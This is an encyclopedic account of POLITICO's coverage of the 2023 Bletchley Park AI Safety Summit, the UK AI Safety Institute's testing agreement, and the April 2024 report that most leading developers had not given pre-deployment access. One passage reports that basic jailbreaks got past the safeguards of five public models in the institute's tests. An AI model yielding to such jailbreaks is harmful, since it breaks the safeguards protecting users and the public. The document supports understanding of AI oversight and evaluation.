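# POLITICO's coverage of the UK AI Safety Summit and AI Safety Institute

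## The Bletchley Park summit of 2023 and POLITICO's reporting on who shaped it

POLITICO is an American political news company that the banker Robert Allbritton founded in 2007. Its European edition started in 2015 as a joint venture with the German publisher Axel Springer, which later bought the whole company. The edition has an office in London and sells subscriptions to specialist policy coverage, including on technology. In 2023 and 2024 its reporters followed two projects of Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister. These were the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and the AI Safety Institute, which his government launched there and which was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Their best-known report, published in April 2024, said that most leading AI companies had not given the institute the early access to models that Sunak had announced. Earlier coverage examined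 the people who influenced him. This account of POLITICO's articles is based on independent publications that cite or discuss them, not on the articles themselves.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Pre-deployment testing is testing such a model for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards before its public release. Testers might check whether the model can help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and whether a persistent user can get past its refusals. Before release, the company can still fix the model or hold it back, but nobody can recall a model once its files are free to download. An outside body can test an unreleased model only with the company's permission, called pre-deployment access, because the model is on machines the company controls.

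Singling out frontier models was a new idea in 2023. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy from the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains that the computing power behind the most capable models was growing about fourfold a year, so few companies could afford to build them, and a government could watch those few and leave everyone else alone. Critics answered that the approach would concentrate power and spend effort on speculative security risks. Anderljung took part in this debate as lead author of a 2023 paper that proposed regulating frontier AI.

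Sunak gave one reason for the government to have its own testers at the Royal Society on 26 October 2023. He said that the only people testing frontier models were the people building them, and that even they did not fully understand the technology, so the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework". Government testing could also help officials see how AI is progressing. According to TIME, governments once had an inside view of the progress of the most advanced technology, but private companies now build the leading AI. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who advised Sunak's government, told the magazine that governments had protocols for talking to each other but, until 2023, had none for talking to OpenAI or Anthropic.

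### From the June announcement to the summit

In its March 2023 white paper on AI regulation, the government put growth first and called specific action on foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT) premature. In the spring it announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce to build national capability and encourage the adoption of safe and reliable models. In May the chief executives of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic met Sunak. They discussed existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity, and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. Ritchie and colleagues take this account of the meeting from a 2024 POLITICO article by Manancourt.

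Sunak then announced the promise of access in his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) on 12 June. He said the three companies had promised "early or priority access" to their models to support safety research and the design of better tests. He named no models, set no dates and did not define either adjective. Early access suggests access before a model goes on sale, but because the promise was "early or priority", a company could plausibly meet it by giving priority access to a model already on sale. A week later, The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) reported that it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share. In the speech, Sunak also confirmed that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety and presented the £100 million as money for safety research.

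As its policy changed, Sunak's government turned the taskforce towards safety, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce and put Ian Hogarth in charge. Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur, had signed an open letter that March calling for a six-month pause in training models larger than OpenAI's GPT-4, and had written in the *Financial Times* that "we are not powerless to slow down this race". Clifford, who was on first-name terms with the heads of the leading AI firms, had helped model the taskforce on Britain's COVID-19 vaccine taskforce. He also led the preparations for the summit.

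Governments, companies, researchers and a few civil society groups met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) says the purpose was to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI. On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which the UK government (2023) presented as a shared understanding of the opportunities and risks of frontier AI and of the need for governments to act together. Some accounts include the EU and count 29 signatories. The declaration was not legally binding. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes it as a political commitment to cooperate, and the summit as the first high-level international political process to focus on advanced AI.

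On the second day, a smaller group of governments met ten companies and agreed to work together on testing. The UK government published the terms in a Chair's Statement, *Safety Testing* (2023). The participants also backed a "State of the Science" report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and further summits in South Korea and France. The United States had taken a firmer line at home. President Biden's executive order, timed to coincide with the summit, required American developers of systems more advanced than any then in existence to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. Sunak had said the week before the summit that Britain would not "rush to regulate".

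That same day the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, and Hogarth remained its chair. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* said that the institute would test new frontier models before and after release, and that its first task was to set up processes for testing the powerful models due in 2024 before they launched. It would examine risks ranging from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the extreme case of humanity losing control of AI. Executives of seven AI companies supplied statements welcoming the launch, but none mentioned access to an unreleased model. Dario Amodei of Anthropic praised independent evaluation, and Sam Altman of OpenAI looked forward to working with the institute.

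### The invitation to China

Sunak's decision to invite China divided his own party. His predecessor Liz Truss wrote asking him to reconsider and to work with allies instead of "those seeking to subvert freedom and democracy". Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) noted that the invitation sat oddly with recent British policy. The government had called China an "epoch-defining" challenge, shut Huawei out of the 5G network and joined allies in blaming Chinese state-backed actors for a wave of cyberattacks. Sunak replied that any serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage the leading AI powers. Chatham House added that China had already written detailed AI rules and so had something to contribute.

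POLITICO also covered this dispute in a 2023 article by Casalicchio and Manancourt, "We won't cut China out of AI summit over spying scandal, UK says". Ritchie and colleagues cite it for the view in Sunak's team that an agreement without China would mean far less.

China attended the summit and signed the declaration. Henshall (2023), in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, reported mixed views on how much that mattered. Bill Drexel, of the Center for a New American Security, thought real cooperation was unlikely while Washington was restricting China's supply of advanced chips. Robert Trager of Oxford pointed to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on despite bad relations. The Chinese vice-minister Wu Zhaohui used his opening remarks to defend the open release of AI models and every nation's right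 to develop the technology. The Chair's Statement does not list China among the governments at the testing session, a limit on its engagement that mattered for the institute.

### Clarke's article and the argument over influence

POLITICO published Laurie Clarke's "How Silicon Valley Doomers are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans" on 14 September 2023, seven weeks before the summit. The title alleges that British policy was being shaped by "doomers" from the American technology industry, a mocking name for people who think AI may well wipe out humanity. The article's web address also mentions a "pivot" by Sunak towards safety and suggests a connection to effective altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and its donors have paid for much of the work on extinction risk from AI.

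The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the power of large technology companies, cites the article for the claim that fears about existential risk "often eclipsed the long list of material harms" from corporate control of AI, and drew attention away from passing new laws and enforcing old ones. The claim is about policy fights in general and appears in a passage mostly about the United States, but the article is about one British prime minister. AI Now repeats none of Clarke's evidence. It also argues that official interest in existential risk tied governments more closely to the industry, since most of the resulting safety work was voluntary and company-led. It says this was true of both the British and American institutes, but its two examples, partnerships with Scale AI and Anthropic, both involved the American one.

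AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, used stronger language. Its opinion piece *'Safety Washing' at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published three weeks after the event, credits "Politico reporters" with showing that AI policy fellows with billionaire backers had "infiltrated" both the Biden and Sunak administrations. The piece names no reporter or article. Because it also covers Washington, it probably draws on more than Clarke's reporting, and "infiltrated" may be AlgoSoc's own word. Like AI Now, AlgoSoc argued that attention to hypothetical superintelligence distracts from harms that researchers have already documented.

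AlgoSoc's other argument concerns safety testing rather than influence, and if it is right, the institute's work was misconceived from the start. AlgoSoc argued that safety engineers in aviation and nuclear power learned long ago that reliable software can still be unsafe, because harm arises from how software interacts with people and other systems in use. It also argued that frontier models are so flexible and complex that nobody can vouch for them, which makes a "safe frontier model" a contradiction in terms. Testing a model in isolation would then miss most of the danger. AlgoSoc also expected companies to retest until they got the answer they wanted, as the Peanut Corporation of America did with salmonella before an outbreak that killed nine people. The retesting worry is, if anything, a reason to have testers outside the company. The argument that harm arises in use is harder to answer,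 but it is more a reason not to rely on pre-deployment testing alone than a reason not to do it.

A third group criticised individuals. The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), a report by campaigning journalists, alleged that the taskforce was "riddled with conflicts of interest" and included several effective altruists. It lists Clarke's article among its sources, but the allegations are The Citizens' own, not POLITICO's. Byline Times (2023) published a version of the investigation two days before the summit and included the government's position that Hogarth was responsible for identifying and addressing any actual or perceived conflict.

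Apart from Clarke, the evidence for the companies' influence is that they plainly had access to Sunak and that the taskforce's purpose changed within weeks of the May meeting. The claim that the chief executives pressed for a summit also comes from POLITICO, so it is not independent support. Other people were also pushing for action in those months. The Conservative MP Damian Collins had cited the pause letter in the Commons in April and argued that companies should have to show their systems were safe. In 2018, a House of Lords committee had proposed that Britain host a summit on the ethical use of AI, while dismissing talk of superintelligence as out of touch with reality. The 2023 summit had a different subject, and the companies' warnings were probably one of several reasons for the change. In September 2025 the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior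 Advisor Anthropic PBC* (2025) dealt with Sunak's paid post at one of the three companies. A job taken two years later is not evidence of his motives at the time, though critics may find it telling.

Others shared the critics' narrower objection to the summit's framing. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor who chaired the advisory board of the government's data ethics centre, told The Record that Hogarth's focus on artificial general intelligence was "a misleading framing" that left open what regulators should do now. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, agreed that the summit had emphasised long-term risks, but still judged it a substantive contribution to global governance.

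Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, made the fullest case for the summit in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He attended the first day and reported that doomerism "dominated some of the Bletchley discussions, but by no means all". Meta had sent its chief scientist Yann LeCun and its policy head Nick Clegg to argue the optimists' side. Martin placed himself between the camps, among people who see AI as a set of separate and manageable security problems. He defended the summit mainly by arguing that nobody held such a meeting when engineers were building the internet without security in mind, and that the realistic alternative to Bletchley was no meeting.

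Matthew Gill reached a similar verdict in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, written for the Institute for Government, a London think tank. He thought the announcements were close to the best anyone could have expected two weeks earlier, even if the aims were narrow, and he found Sunak's public interview of Elon Musk oddly deferential. He also noted that prime-time news had focused more on driverless cars and possible cancer cures than on human obsolescence. That weakens the idea that fear of extinction had come to dominate public discussion, but it doesn't show what happened inside government.

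Martin conceded more to the critics than his title suggests. He warned against regulatory capture, in which established companies shape rules to keep out competitors, and he shared the worry that preparing for remote catastrophes could draw effort away from present harms. He wrote that governments had once prepared for a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" that never came, while ordinary software flaws let criminals and hostile states steal data on an industrial scale. He saw the dispute as one over how to divide limited staff and money between the two kinds of risk. The institute's launch remit covered both. AI Now and AlgoSoc charged that one concern had displaced the other in the government's attention, but they offered no figures for how the government actually divided its effort.

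## What governments and companies agreed about testing in November 2023

British ministers and officials described the testing agreement of 2 November 2023 in different ways, which matters when judging whether an AI company broke a promise to the institute. The Chair's Statement, which contains the terms, did not commit any company to give anyone a model. The government used stronger language in a press release that day, and Sunak went further in his closing speech. Six days later Matt Clifford, who had led the preparations for the summit, told MPs that nine companies had agreed to let governments test their next models before release.

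### The written terms and the announcements

The UK government listed the participants at the top of the Chair's Statement: ten countries, the European Union, and Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. They "recognised the importance" of bringing governments and developers together to test the next generation of models for risks to national security, safety and society, which is weaker than committing to do it. They also acknowledged that developers have a responsibility to run safety tests, and that models should be tested for harmful capabilities before and after deployment. Governments planned to build up their own testing capacity and work towards shared methods. The statement never uses the word "access", and its only deadline applied to the British institute's preparations for testing the 2024 models.

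Geography also limited the agreement. Governments accepted a growing role in seeing that outsiders evaluate frontier models "developed within their countries", under local law and with other governments' help "as appropriate". Most of the companies were American, so the US government would be responsible for most of the models. Britain's clearest claim was over Google DeepMind, which is based in London and was the only company the UK government named as a partner in its summary of the institute's launch. A country where a company only sold its model gained no right to test the model itself. It kept its existing responsibility to protect its citizens, and other governments planned to send it their test results when they could do so safely.

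The UK government wrote in its press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, that countries and companies had "agreed a ground-breaking plan". The plan gave governments a role in seeing that models were tested externally, so companies would no longer be solely responsible for judging whether their models were safe. The release omits the qualification about where a company developed its model, so a reader could easily suppose that any of the governments might test any of the models. It still does not promise access. Some of the governments quoted in it were reserved. Germany was "interestedly taking notice" of the institute, and Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said that voluntary commitments would mean little without more accountability.

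In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak announced a "landmark agreement" between like-minded governments and AI companies to "work together on testing the safety of new AI models" before release. He said it rested on "a series of principles", which fairly describes the Chair's Statement. He then welcomed the companies' agreement "to deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models", which has no counterpart in the Statement. A week earlier, in the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he had said that the companies had already given Britain privileged access. He did not define "privileged". The term could cover models already on sale, for example with the safety filters switched off, as could the "early or priority access" he announced in June. Infosecurity Magazine took him to mean access to future models before their public release.

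UKTN (2023), a British technology news site, also found it unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding, and noted that Labour had promised that day to make independent testing before release compulsory. Sunak thought that "binding requirements" would probably be necessary but preferred to move quickly without laws for the time being, according to LBC's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023).

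The strongest official wording is in the Chair's Summary, a longer account of the whole summit that is easy to confuse with the Chair's Statement. In the Summary, the UK government wrote that the companies had agreed to support independent testing of the next iteration of their models, and it welcomed "commitments from companies in attendance to work with the Institute" to allow pre-deployment testing. The Summary refers readers to the Chair's Statement for details of the testing plan, but the Statement contains no commitment by the companies to let the British institute test their unreleased models. Scully (2023), a junior technology minister, repeated the Summary's stronger wording in a written statement to Parliament on 9 November, so MPs received it as the government's formal position.

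### Clifford's evidence and Donelan's assurance

On 8 November, two days before his job as Sunak's representative ended, Clifford appeared before the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (the Commons committee), which examines the work of the department that housed the institute. In the committee's transcript, *Oral evidence* (2023), he describes an agreement between nine prominent makers of large language models and the G7 countries, Singapore, South Korea and Australia. He said that before releasing their next generation of models, the companies would "work with Governments, including national security actors, to do pre-deployment testing" for the most extreme risks. The agreement he described covers a narrower range of risks than the Chair's Statement, which also includes harms to society, but it is much firmer about what the companies would do.

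He gave two reasons for wanting governments involved. Companies don't have the secret knowledge of cyber and biological threats that some tests require. OpenAI could also spend six months testing GPT-4 because it had no serious rival at the time, but commercial pressure would now push it to release a new model sooner.

Clifford also said the government wanted testers to get a model in the form in which the public would get it. If the company planned to offer a chatbot, they could test the model through a chatbot. If customers would be able to fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data), testers should be able to do so too. If the company intended to release the model openly, they should test the full model. The institute was not asking for the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) because it did not need them for tests of this kind. It wanted assurance that a company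 would not use the testers' questions to train later versions, since a question about building a weapon can itself contain sensitive information.

The Labour MP Dawn Butler asked whether the developers had agreed to provide full access. Clifford told her to read the statement from the second day, which he said showed that they "agree to provide access consistent with pre-deployment testing". That document, the Chair's Statement, has no such sentence and doesn't support his claim. Clifford organised the summit, so he was well placed to know of any understanding reached in the room and may have been reporting one. When Butler pressed him, he said that the agreement was not law, that the companies had entered it in good faith, and that "in theory, they can renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

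The number of companies also varied between accounts, and there was no published list of signatories to check it against. The Chair's Statement lists ten names, or nine companies if Google and Google DeepMind count as one. Clifford told the committee that all nine had signed up, including Elon Musk's xAI. But in a post on 2 November he had referred to "eight major AI companies", and Infosecurity Magazine left xAI off its list of those that had agreed to deepen access. Later in the hearing, Clifford said that "seven very large corporations" were having to give access for testing. These were probably the seven companies that had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, a group that did not include xAI or the French company Mistral.

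Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, spoke with more confidence in the Commons the next day. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit*, Donelan (2023) told MPs that the summit had secured "Government-led testing pre-deployment" and assured them that it would cover the models due within six months. Labour's Matt Rodda asked what would happen if a company stopped cooperating, and how the government would compel a newcomer to join. Donelan answered that a law would take about a year to pass and that the next models would arrive sooner. That was a reason to start with a voluntary scheme, but it answered neither of Rodda's questions, and without the companies' cooperation she had no way to ensure that the testing would happen.

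Donelan was more careful about the legal position when she appeared before the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 13 December. She said the companies had "voluntarily signed up" to allow pre-deployment testing (*Oral evidence*, 2023). The institute had tested some older models but none of the next-generation models, which she said were not ready.

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee took the agreement in its strong sense. Its May 2024 report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, warned against releasing future models "without the promised independent assessment". Rowe's *MPs on AI*, a summary of the report for a security trade magazine, described a developer's refusal to give access as "in contravention of the agreement" at the summit.

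### A model that only American testers see

Suppose a Californian company finishes a model it intends to sell in Britain. It lets the American government's testers examine the model for a month, shows the British institute nothing, and then puts the model on sale.

The company has kept to the Chair's Statement. The US, where the company developed the model, arranged an external evaluation before release and was free to decide whether British help was appropriate. The UK could fairly expect the US to share the results if it was safe to do so. But the plan to share results was between governments, so the company would not be at fault if the UK never received them.

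It has also kept to the plan in the press release, which gave governments a role in testing, since one government has now performed that role. A leading role in a joint effort does not entitle the British institute to see every model, though ministers might feel let down because Sunak said in the release that the institute would play "a vital role in leading this work".

Judged by Sunak's speech, the result is mixed. A government and a company have worked together on testing a new model before release, which satisfies the "landmark agreement". But the company has not deepened Britain's access to its models in any ordinary sense. Its best defence would be that it had given the institute fuller access to an older model, and that Sunak never specified unreleased ones.

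The company has probably broken the agreement as Clifford described it. He said only that companies would work with "Governments", and a lawyer might argue that one government is enough. But he described a deal with the whole group of countries, and he spoke to the committee as though the British institute would be among the testers. He also explained China's absence from the session by saying that countries would work with "companies that operate in their jurisdictions", and American developers operate in Britain. The Chair's Statement assigns a model to the country where the company developed it, while Clifford's explanation includes every participating country where the company does business. Whether the company in this example broke the agreement depends on which account is used.

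The example most clearly breaches the commitments described in the Chair's Summary, which were to work with the British institute. The commitments also covered other countries' institutes, including the American one, but in addition to the work with Britain.

Companies had practical reasons to prefer the narrower reading, since several governments might otherwise each want weeks with the same unreleased model. Meta raised the problem of multiple jurisdictions in 2024. In May of that year, sixteen companies agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the summit in Seoul. As quoted in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025), they said they should share with trusted actors, "including their respective home governments", details that are too sensitive to publish. That commitment covers information rather than the models themselves, but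 it also singles out home governments.

### What the companies had put in writing

Neither the government nor any company appears to have published a signed text setting out what each company had to do. If such duties existed, they were probably in the separate access agreements that Clifford mentioned to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. He called these "hugely complex" because of the commercial secrets, intellectual property and security risks involved, and said that officials were still negotiating them with the three companies that had promised access in June. Elsewhere in the hearing he spoke of access agreements "that we have", so the two sides may already have settled some terms. A company could therefore have welcomed testing in principle at Bletchley while it was still negotiating when the testers would get a model and what they could do with it.

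The institute's founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), also treats access as something still to be obtained. In it, ministers wrote that leading companies had promised the taskforce "priority access" and that they "will seek" the same for the institute. The January 2024 update kept that wording. The paper also said that the institute was not a regulator, would not certify any model as safe and would not be responsible for release decisions. Even with full access, then, it could not have stopped a company from releasing a model.

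The participants seem to have understood that they had created no binding duties. According to the UK government, several suggested at the summit that voluntary commitments would need a legal or regulatory footing "in due course", and some suggested that developers might have to prove a model safe before deploying it. They left both ideas for later summits. In October 2025 a technology minister, answering a parliamentary question, still described the institute's testing as a "voluntary collaboration" with developers (Narayan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*).

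On this evidence, the companies made a political commitment to cooperate with government testing before release. The more specific claim that each of them promised to let the British institute test its next model rests on reports from British ministers and officials, and no company's published statements confirm it. On the institute's own website, *First AI Safety Summit* makes a weaker claim than the ministers did, recording agreement on "the importance of testing". A post on the blog AI Lab Watch, *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, called the companies' commitments to the institute "unclear". The Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, at first wrote in its newsletter that leading companies had "committed to sharing their models before deployment", but then reworded the passage to attribute the commitment to Sunak's announcement.

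## The April 2024 report on missing access and the response to it

In February 2024, more than two months before POLITICO's report, Hogarth (2024) wrote in *Third progress report* that the institute had begun pre-deployment testing of "models from leading AI companies", but he did not name the companies or models. The tests covered misuse (help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks), effects on individuals and society, the ability of systems to act on their own, and the strength of safeguards. Hogarth had recruited 23 technical researchers and wanted 50 to 60 by the end of the year.

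A day later, techUK's *Third Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* (2024), a summary by a technology trade body, described the testing as "for companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind". Hogarth had not mentioned Anthropic, so techUK may have guessed this from the list of companies at the summit. According to the UK government's *Spring Budget puts UK on fast-track to becoming science and technology superpower* (2024), the chancellor said in his March Budget that the institute's evaluations of frontier models before and after release were the first by any government, but he did not name the models either.

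Greg Clark, the Conservative MP who chaired the Commons committee, asked about this in the House on 17 April. He said developers were about to release more sophisticated models, and asked Donelan to confirm that the institute had had access to them, "as was agreed at Bletchley Park", and to say whether developers had changed their models at the institute's request. According to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2024), Donelan replied that the institute was the first in the world to test models both before and after deployment, in line with the Bletchley agreement. She would not say which models, because that was "highly commercially sensitive information". On changes, she said only that the government expected developers to act when testers found risks.

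### What POLITICO reported and how the companies explained themselves

POLITICO's article, "Rishi Sunak struggles to implement his 'landmark' AI testing deal", came out two days later, on 19 April. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee summarised it as reporting that only Google DeepMind had let the institute test a model, Gemini, before release, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had yet to grant access to their unreleased models. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #34*, from 1 May, reports the same about these companies and adds that Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful publicly available language model, without giving the institute any time to test it.

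The committee's phrase "yet to grant" could mean that some of the three companies were still negotiating, whereas the newsletter's "failed to share" implies that they had missed an obligation. There was nothing left to negotiate for Claude 3, which was already on sale and so could no longer be tested before deployment. The same was true of Llama 3, because Meta had already released its weights when the newsletter appeared.

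Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". It is difficult because a company has to keep an unfinished model running for outsiders, and control who can use it, while its own engineers are still changing the systems it runs on. But Google DeepMind had apparently managed this with the same institute, so the difficulties can't have been prohibitive.

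According to the Center for AI Safety, a Meta spokesperson replied that the company was American, so only American rules should bind it. This was an odd reply to the institute, which was not a regulator and was asking for voluntary cooperation. It fits better with the Chair's Statement, which left each government responsible for models developed in its own country. The Center for AI Safety objected that the United States had agreed to work with Britain on testing. However, the one joint exercise the two governments had promised, in an agreement of 2 April, was to be on a publicly accessible model, and the American institute had only just announced its leadership team. Meta's position therefore probably meant that no government would test its next model before release.

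Other people at the companies, whom the newsletter does not name, worried that testing could leak trade secrets or slow down releases. Clifford had already told MPs in November that officials were negotiating over trade secrets. The worry about delay is harder to reconcile with the scheme's purpose. In evidence quoted in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's report, Emran Mian, a senior official in the technology department, gave the companies' "rush to market" as one reason not to rely on their testing alone. The newsletter attributes no reason to OpenAI by name.

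The Center for AI Safety assumed that AI companies had made safety commitments, and concluded that nobody should trust them to keep the ones that conflict with their business interests. It wanted legislators to make the commitments binding. It pointed to the British government's stated plan for "targeted, binding requirements" and to a California bill that would require companies to certify, before releasing a model, that they had assessed and reduced catastrophic risks.

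### Whether the companies had promised access

The Center for AI Safety also posted the newsletter to the Effective Altruism Forum, where a commenter suspected that POLITICO had "hallucinated" the companies' commitment, or that the claim had been exaggerated as it was repeated. The commenter had seen no good source for it, but had not heard anyone at a company deny it either.

The newsletter's author replied by citing as evidence Sunak's closing speech, a news article on the speech and the UK government's press release. He thought the companies had very likely agreed, at least verbally, to work with governments on testing before release, and added that they had not disputed the agreement when asked for comment. He accepted that nobody had published a text and that it would be wrong to accuse the companies of breaking specific written commitments, but he thought they had probably broken the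 spirit of a handshake agreement.

A commenter then suggested that the agreement consisted only of the summit's session on safety testing, which was "devoid of specific commitments". The author found it strange that no company had said so, but conceded that if the commenter was right, the companies had not violated the agreement.

He then corrected the opening paragraph, attributing the commitment to Sunak and writing that POLITICO's reporting "suggests", rather than "shows", that the commitments had fallen through. He kept the heading, which accuses AI labs of failing to uphold their safety commitments, and the conclusion about trust. The corrected newsletter therefore makes much the same accusation as the original, on evidence he had admitted was weaker than he first thought.

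RobertM raised the same doubt in *RobertM's Shortform* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. He had seen people on Twitter accuse OpenAI and Anthropic of breaking commitments to the institute, and he asked for concrete evidence. He had found only an ambiguous statement by Sunak, who might have had a reason to overstate his success. RobertM later found what he took to be the agreed plan. It contained no promise by the named companies to submit future models to the institute, and none of the news reports he had found linked to it. He thought it was also bad for companies to be vague, but he worried that attacking them over promises they never made gives them less reason to keep the promises they do make.

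One person replied that many people in AI policy, including some at the institute, had told them such commitments existed. This person thought a miscommunication was plausible, but said companies should have corrected a belief they knew officials held. Others suggested that a company might stay silent because it was still negotiating its commitments with the institute, or because it did not want to contradict a prime minister in public.

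Those reasons weaken the newsletter author's main argument, that companies with a good defence would have used it. Even a company that had made no promise might have kept quiet to stay on good terms with the government. The critics were right that nobody had produced a written promise of access. That makes it harder to accuse the companies of breaking their word, but it doesn't affect POLITICO's claims about who had given access. It also doesn't help Sunak much, because if POLITICO was right, his own institute was getting unreleased models from only one of the four companies.

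### Whether POLITICO had the facts right

Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion disputed the article's claims about access. The commenter said that people at the institute and at "OpenAI or Anthropic" had told them privately that the article was "very wrong" and that Google DeepMind was not the only company sharing models before deployment. They added that it was hard to say more because information about unreleased models is secret.

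This is weak evidence. The commenter gave no names, did not say how many people had talked and would not say which of the two companies was involved. The contacts also worked for organisations that the article had embarrassed. Still, staff at the institute would know the truth, and secrecy is a believable reason for the lack of detail. A company may also have begun sharing a model after POLITICO did its reporting, in which case both accounts could be accurate.

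Hogarth's February statement is better evidence against POLITICO's report. Taken literally, "models from leading AI companies" means that at least two companies had given access by then. techUK's reference to Anthropic also supports this, but it adds little because techUK was paraphrasing Hogarth. According to Tech Policy Press' *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*, Anthropic had given access by June 2024, but that access could have begun after April.

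A month after POLITICO's article, Hogarth wrote in the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that "we ran our tests on a frontier model before it was deployed". He said this was the exercise the chancellor had announced in the Budget. The government's March press release had referred to "models", which could mean one model tested before release and several afterwards. Hogarth also reported "real engagement from the leading companies" on pre-deployment testing and promised to share more later.

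Hogarth's statement shows that by early March the institute had tested at least one model before its release, so the companies had not shut it out completely. POLITICO's account would also lead readers to expect just one model. If a second company had given access, Hogarth had an obvious reason to mention it a month after an embarrassing report. But he was describing a particular exercise, not listing everything the institute had done, and he named neither the model nor its developer. "Engagement" could mean anything from a series of meetings to full access. He also did not say how long the testers had the model, what they found or whether the developer changed anything as a result.

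The institute did publish some results that day, from its April tests of five publicly available models. Even basic jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) worked against their safeguards. The results showed that the institute could run useful tests, but it hadn't needed early access for these. Hogarth had also softened his description of the Bletchley agreement. In February he had written that nine companies agreed to work with governments to test their next models before and after release. In May he wrote that leading companies had agreed "to collaborate on safety evaluations".

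The companies' comments are probably the best support for POLITICO's report. Meta and Anthropic gave reasons why pre-deployment testing by the institute was inappropriate or difficult, and in the newsletter's account neither claimed to have taken part in it. Jack Clark's remark would be strange if Anthropic had already given access. There is no similar comment from OpenAI, so POLITICO's claim about it is the hardest to check.

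### The questions in Parliament

Five days after the article appeared, a member of the House of Lords asked how the institute would report its findings to Parliament. Viscount Camrose, a junior technology minister, answered on 9 May that the institute would publish findings where appropriate, taking into account proprietary, sensitive and national security information.

The Commons committee went further in its report of 28 May. It praised the institute's researchers but was "concerned by suggestions" that the institute could not access unreleased models. "If true", it wrote, this would undermine the institute's mission and its ability to increase public trust in AI. The committee had not established the facts itself and relied on POLITICO's article and Donelan's refusal to answer for its evidence on this point, so its report is not independent confirmation.

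The committee asked the government which models the institute had tested before deployment, how it had tested them and what it had found. It also asked whether developers had made changes as a result, and whether any had declined to make changes the institute requested. It asked which models the institute had been unable to access and why, and it asked the government to name any developer that had refused access and give the developer's justification.

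Some later accounts were less cautious than the committee's report. In the report, the committee called a refusal a contravention of the "reported agreement" at Bletchley, but it dropped the word "reported" in its press release, which WiredGov's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* reproduces. In the same release, Greg Clark said the summit had produced an agreement "that developers would submit new models to the AI Safety Institute", which goes further than the Chair's Statement. Rowe then stated as fact that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models, but Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* attributed the claim to POLITICO. Computer Weekly's journalists asked the technology department whether it had tested all the models that companies had agreed to share, and got no response.

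This was the committee's last substantive report before the July 2024 general election, so the reply came from the new Labour government. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published the reply on 10 January 2025, more than seven months after its request. Whittaker, in *Governance of AI*, a summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, reported that the institute was working with several developers but that the government could not publish many of the details because they were commercially sensitive. A summary by another law firm, Wiggin, also titled *Governance of AI*, adds that work was continuing on securing access agreements for testing before and after deployment. More than a year after Bletchley, the government was still trying to obtain at least some of the access that Donelan had told MPs was secured. Neither summary mentions a list of tested models or the name of any company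 that had refused.

Commercial sensitivity is a good reason not to discuss a model whose existence is still secret, but a weaker one for Claude 3, which had been on sale for ten months by the time of the reply. Saying whether the institute had tested it before release would have revealed nothing about how it works. The government may also have worried that publicly naming a company could end its cooperation, since the scheme was voluntary. The policy continued after the dispute, and in January 2026 Narayan told an MP that the government does not give "a running commentary" on which models the institute can test.

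### The argument against voluntary access

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body that studies data and AI, used the reporting to argue that Parliament should give the AI Safety Institute legal powers. It wrote in *Safety first?* (2024), published four weeks after POLITICO's article, that three of the four major developers had failed to provide the access the AI Safety Institute requested, and that voluntary agreements were "fraying". The Ada Lovelace Institute listed Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic as having committed to give access, but not Meta, which POLITICO counted among the three companies that had given none. By this account, only two of those three had broken a commitment.

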